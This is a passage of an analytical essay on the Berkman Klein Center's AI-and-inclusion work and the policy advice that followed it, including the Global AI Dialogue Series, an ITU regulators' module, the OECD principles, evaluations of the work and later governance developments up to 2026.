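
It is hard to tell how much Smith and Neupane took from the Center's package. They thank Gasser, Ashar and their colleagues for feedback, and Ashar counts himself as a contributor or adviser to the paper. The clearest sign of borrowing is a sentence on self-determination, which is too close to the Center's wording to be a coincidence. The Center had written that policymakers must enable communities to "actively drive the discussion and deployment" of AI, and Smith and Neupane want communities to "actively drive discussions around the development and deployment" of the applications that affect them.

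The case for a wider influence is weaker. Smith and Neupane name seven reports that their recommendations draw on, and the package is not among them. Several recommendations resemble questions in the matrix, including those on testing systems for bias and involving users in design. But many people were proposing these things in 2018, and two of the seven reports came from AI Now, which worked on similar problems. The paper's three areas don't follow the matrix either. The package probably gave Smith and Neupane some language and confirmed what they already thought.

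They also go further than the Center in some useful ways. They recommend a survey, at least every two years, of AI applications, policies, open datasets and skills in the Global South. They also want research on which applications work and for whom, with results broken down by gender, race, and social and economic status. The research should cover wider social effects as well as efficiency. This is not yet a finished measure, and they admit it may require new methods, but a funder could commission such a study.

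Smith and Neupane cite one estimate that 47 per cent of jobs could be automated within 10 to 20 years, and another of 9 per cent, which allowed for jobs that machines can only partly do. They also cite a report that up to 85 per cent of jobs in Ethiopia were at risk. They concede that the gloomy forecasts had little evidence behind them, and they recommend tracking what actually happens to employment.

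The Center had asked for research to be designed jointly across regions. Smith and Neupane want researchers in the Global South to lead and carry out the research. They propose a global fund for centres of excellence there. The centres would advise governments and work with affected communities. This proposal is stronger than the Center's because researchers with their own budget can choose the question, while partners in someone else's project may only be able to comment on it. Smith and Neupane acknowledge that they write from a funding institution in the Global North and that this influences their view.

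Smith and Neupane are more optimistic about bias than many at Rio, and think that removing it "may be mostly a technical fix". The matrix, by contrast, includes the question of how far to seek technical solutions to social problems. Their better argument is that a biased system can make people notice a prejudice they had overlooked and start a public discussion about it. But neither a technical fix nor a public discussion would settle a case like the airport scanner. The 15 recommendations support self-determination, but none would give a community the power to refuse a system.

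## Policy advice, results and later work, 2017 to 2026

While collecting research questions on AI and inclusion, the Berkman Klein Center also talked to policymakers. From June 2017 it held workshops in Asia, Europe and the United States, called the Global AI Dialogue Series. In 2018 Ashar and his colleagues drew on these workshops to write advice for governments. They put the information asymmetry between AI companies and regulators first among the problems. The term "information asymmetry" had a much broader meaning when the series began.

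### The dialogues

The Seoul workshop of 23 June 2017 brought together 35 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society in Asia and the United States. The Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* memo on the meeting starts with the gap between a small group of AI experts and the large population their systems affect. The participants then described several narrower gaps:

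- **Data.** Large Chinese companies shared data with research institutions, which sped up research but also concentrated the technology in a few hands. South Koreans said their country had too little data, and that its companies felt no pressure at home to invest in AI.
- **Language.** Many researchers in China and Japan could read American work, but few Americans could read theirs.
- **Knowledge.** The Chinese company Tencent had surveyed more than 3,000 of its own employees and found a large gap between those who understood AI and those who did not.

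The language gap puts Americans at a disadvantage, so not all of these gaps favour the rich West. Participants still feared an "AI Divide" within and between countries, ten months before IDRC's paper used the phrase. They proposed a global repository of research, courses for executives and free online teaching. These would help with knowledge, but countries that lack data would still need someone who has it to agree to share it.

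Two weeks before the Rio symposium, the Center co-hosted a workshop in Bogotá with a new internet research centre at the Universidad del Rosario. *Inclusion in Action*, the Center's account of the day, mentions AI mainly in connection with an exercise in which participants imagined Colombia in 2100. The 45 participants mostly discussed inclusion after the civil war, such as how former combatants could use digital technology to take part in civic life. They outlined 17 possible case studies, each with a place, a list of actors, a research question and a policy proposal, which made them more practical than most of the question matrix.

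The organisers paid for indigenous and Afro-Colombian women to travel to Bogotá. Magnolia Morales Zamora, of the national indigenous organisation, said that her people were still struggling for their right to autonomy. The argument for self-determination made later at Rio was similar. Barbara Santos, who ran creative workshops with indigenous people in the Amazon, wanted inclusion to work in both directions, with the rest of society also learning from minorities.

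The next two dialogues were more about measurement. The Beijing workshop in December 2017 focused on ways to measure AI's effects on social inclusion, among other things, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* note on the event. In Hong Kong, 35 experts agreed that research should move from market figures to measures of impact, according to the Center's *Global AI Dialogue Series* (2018). Investment in start-ups, for example, is easy to count but reveals little about who gains from their products. The experts had found the main gap in the Center's research agenda, but they did not propose an actual measure in their five conclusions.

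They also concluded that users, industry and government share responsibility for reducing AI's risks. This is a lot to expect of users, who usually know the least about a system and have the least power to change it.

By July 2018 the series had included meetings in the United States, South Korea, mainland China, Hong Kong, Switzerland and Italy, and the Center planned others in Singapore and Thailand. The Berkman Klein Center's *Embracing AI for the Social Good* called the series a "listening tour" and invited collaborators from the Global South. But most of the listening had taken place in areas with strong technology industries. Officials there would naturally worry about keeping up with companies, which may be one reason information asymmetry came first in the advice.

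### The module for regulators

Ashar lists three texts of policy advice from 2018. The first, *Global Governance and Inclusion: Reframing the Debate Around AI*, was an essay on lessons from the Initiative. The most detailed was a module for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, which released it that July as a draft for comment.

In *Module on Setting the Stage for AI Governance*, Gasser, Budish and Ashar (2018) advise against a single comprehensive framework for AI. There was too little evidence about AI's effects on society, researchers were still working out what to ask about problems such as online hate speech, and existing rules on medicine, cars and data already covered parts of the field. The module therefore suggests that governments develop separate pieces that can work together. To help them do this, it sorts policymakers' concerns into four groups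 and offers tools for each.

| Concern | Suggested tools | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Companies know more about AI than governments do | Short-term posts for experts, links with universities, public consultation | The World Bank's SkillFinder, which locates expertise among its 27,000 employees, consultants and alumni |
| Governments cannot act alone, because companies control the technology | Forums that include companies and civil society | Brazil's online debate on its internet rights law in 2009 and 2010 |
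| AI may widen the digital divide, the gap in access to technology | Broadband, support for start-ups, training | Brazil's 2012 auction of radio spectrum, which obliged the buyers to cover rural areas |
| Large companies' data makes them hard to compete with | Balanced intellectual property law, open data, trials under relaxed rules | A Hong Kong scheme in which banks and technology firms tested nearly 30 financial products |

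They start with information asymmetry because, they say, ignorance leads to bad policy even when intentions are good. A government that doesn't know how machine learning can reproduce bias may use it to decide whom to hold before trial and so make an unfair system worse. They compare this with encryption, where two American senators proposed a bill that would in effect have banned secure web browsers.

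Governments cannot match technology companies' salaries, so Gasser and colleagues recommend "tours of duty" that appeal to engineers' sense of civic responsibility. They also want senior technical posts to report directly to an agency's head, since newcomers on short contracts have no time to learn the bureaucracy. Most of their recruitment examples are American. Poorer countries have fewer engineers to recruit and would probably benefit more from another of their suggestions, learning from regulators elsewhere. Staff on short postings may return to the companies they helped regulate, but the module includes no advice on conflicts of interest.

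In their 2017 proposal for the Initiative, which Etulain and colleagues quote, the Center and the Media Lab described a gap between experts and a "very large, uninformed population" that AI would affect. The module treats information asymmetry more narrowly, as a gap between the private and public sectors. This is understandable in a text for regulators, but it leaves out the person whom a court's software rates as dangerous. Informing regulators may or may not protect that person, and it does not give him or her any more say.

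The part on the digital divide is closest to the inclusion work. It opens with a slightly adapted version of the "thoughtful intervention" warning from Ashar and Cortesi's essay. Ashar is the only person who signed both texts, so he probably brought this passage to the module and may well have drafted the text around it.

Gasser and colleagues give the example of companies that use mobile phone records to judge whether people without bank accounts can repay a loan. This could bring credit to people whom banks ignore. But the records also reflect the quality of the local network and how people there use their phones, so the software may wrongly rate someone as a bad credit risk because of a weak signal or a shared phone. Their advice that follows is mostly about infrastructure, start-ups and skills. They want training to reach women and other under-represented groups, and support for start-ups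 to extend beyond big cities.

This is sensible development policy, and telecommunications regulators could act on parts of it. It is less clear that the advice would reach the poorest people. For instance, Gasser and colleagues cite a business incubator in Durban that had created more than 3,000 jobs since 2004, but they do not report who got the jobs.

Two recommendations are also hard to reconcile with other parts of the work. The first is that countries where AI arrives late should treat this as an advantage, because they can learn from others' mistakes. But the fourth concern is that companies with large datasets become harder to challenge over time, so waiting also puts these countries at a disadvantage. The second is to make more data from the Global South open, because its absence leaves gaps in what policymakers know. At Rio, people had objected to foreign companies taking such data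 and keeping the profits. Open data could make this easier, since large companies have the most computing power to exploit it.

They acknowledge that some of their tools contradict each other and say that governing involves difficult trade-offs. They encourage regulators to influence how AI's gains and power are shared, but again do not propose giving communities the power to refuse.

### The OECD

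Ashar's third text, *Open and inclusive development and diffusion of AI*, was an internal contribution to a report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. He says it was submitted in October 2018. The OECD published *Artificial Intelligence in Society* in June 2019, but there is no public evidence of how much it took from his text.

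The Center made a larger claim about the OECD's principles on AI, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019. It wrote in an annual report that its team had given "expert guidance" to the group that developed them. Etulain and colleagues write that this guidance "resulted in" the principles, but they cite a report the Center wrote in January 2019, four months before the adoption, which cannot support the whole statement. The Center's own wording is safer, partly because the group had more than 50 members.

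The first of the five principles covers inclusive growth and well-being, which overlaps with the subject of Ashar's paper. This is weak evidence that the paper influenced the principles, because "inclusive growth" was already a common phrase at the OECD. None of the 42 governments was African.

### What the assessments found

In October 2019 the Berkman Klein Center published a *Report on Impact* for 2017 to 2019. Because the people who did the work wrote it, the report is much better evidence of what they did than of what changed as a result, especially after only two years.

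Etulain and colleagues had more distance and more time. They read over 200 documents and interviewed 30 people, 25 from grantees, three from the two anchor institutions and only two from outside organisations. They also sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight replied. They had to reconstruct the Initiative's theory of change, its account of how the projects would lead to results, because nobody had written one at the start.

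Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change. The evaluators warn that most examples of informing policy were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured". They conclude that the true effect may be larger than reported. It may also be smaller, since grantees have an incentive to claim credit when a law changes.

They found that the Initiative "could have done more" on diversity, given how few of its grantees were outside the United States. All the national and local policy changes they found were in North America. They advise funders to survey a field before choosing grantees, and suggest minimum shares for some countries or limits on some types of institution. Either rule would have changed how the fund distributed its money, most of which went to two institutions in Massachusetts.

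Their evidence on the inclusion work itself is thin. For the Rio symposium, they give the number of participants and countries, which shows interest in the subject but not what people did afterwards. They also record that ITS Rio taught an online course on AI and ethics to 190 students. The Center reported that it helped start a Thai branch of the Digital Asia Hub and a centre for AI and data governance in Singapore, and that its youth team's work had informed UNICEF's guidance on AI for children.

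New institutions in Asia are a more lasting result than a workshop, and the guidance on children could affect practice in many poor countries. But the evaluators did not set out to interview people on whom AI systems had been used, so their method cannot show whether the Initiative made those people better off or gave them more power over the systems.

### Ochigame's criticism

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked in the Media Lab's AI ethics group, was harsher. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, which The Intercept published in December 2019, he argued that technology companies had promoted academic work on ethics to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products. He mainly criticised the Media Lab and the Partnership on AI, an association that large technology companies had founded and that also has academic and campaigning members.

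Some of the evaluators' evidence supports him. Access Now, one of the Initiative's first grantees, left the Partnership in 2020 because it had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes. In 2018, people from the Center and the Media Lab had dinner with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg to give him their views on AI and moderation before he testified to Congress.

The best reply to Ochigame is what other grantees did with the money. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union used it to hire a lawyer and campaign for local bans on government face surveillance, several of which passed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation helped persuade a court to let a defendant examine the DNA software used against him. These are enforceable limits, so the whole programme cannot have been a way of avoiding regulation. However, they mostly restrict governments, and the changes the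 evaluators list at technology companies were largely voluntary, so Ochigame's point about companies still partly holds.

His criticism applies to the inclusion work mainly through the ITU module. Gasser and colleagues recommend the Partnership as a forum where regulators can learn about AI, and thank its executive director for her help. They also prefer flexible principles to fixed rules, such as requiring "a safe distance" between cars rather than 200 feet, and companies often like such flexibility. But they reasonably argue that detailed rules would soon be out of date, and they accept that AI's harms may require regulation. The criticism applies much less to Rio, where participants attacked Facebook and Palantir in front of a Facebook employee.

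### Work after 2019

IDRC did the most to put research led from the Global South into practice. In 2020 it and Sweden's aid agency began a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa, which has supported university laboratories, scholarships and policy research. Britain later joined as a funder. The programme follows Smith and Neupane's recommendations more closely than the Center's, because African institutions run much of the research.

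Ashar returned to the Network of Centers in 2020 to edit and write for *Global Perspectives and Local Realities*, a series of essays on the COVID-19 pandemic. The series resembles the inclusion work in using the Network to compare experiences from different places, though that connection is an inference.

He also lists a 2020 framework by the Humanitarian Data Science and Ethics Group on the ethical use of advanced data science in humanitarian work. His list includes editing and other contributions as well as authorship, so it is unclear how much of the framework is his. One group at Rio had already discussed the risk that data gathered to speed up aid could be abused. Self-determination is also hard to protect in humanitarian work, because people who depend on an agency for food cannot realistically refuse to use its software.

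Ashar then joined the music company Spotify and became head of algorithmic policy. He says he now leads a team called Product Trust Insights. In Spotify's *Responsibly Balancing What Goes Into Your Personalized Recommendations*, he calls work with outside researchers "imperative" and describes a council of experts who advise the company on safety from a global perspective. This seems similar to his earlier interest in connecting decision makers with academics. However, the council only advises, and it does not include representatives of listeners or musicians.

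Ashar describes his current work as keeping safety and inclusion "at the forefront" of technological change. Two of his later papers suggest what this could mean in practice. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, which he wrote with a large group from several disciplines, first appeared in 2022 and was published in a journal in 2024. It examines how systems that choose what people see or hear can reflect the values of the people and societies they serve. The group treats how the different parties should define those values and settle conflicts between them as an open problem. A musician and a listener, for example, may want different things from the same playlist. This is close to the Rio question of who decides, although the link is again an inference.

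*Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (2024) covers structured reviews of the harm an algorithm might do and the difficulties staff have in carrying them out. It therefore approaches affected people indirectly, through the employees who have to anticipate harm to them. Better reviews could prevent a good deal of harm, but when a company does the review internally, its employees still decide what counts as harm and whether to go ahead.

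### Poorer countries in AI governance in 2026

Governments of poorer countries now have a more regular place in these discussions than they had in 2017. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue is much broader than the OECD process, and it gives countries with no AI industry a place to raise objections. But it cannot make binding rules, so these governments gain no new power over the companies that build AI systems. It is also a meeting of states, so communities that distrust their own government will need another way to be heard.
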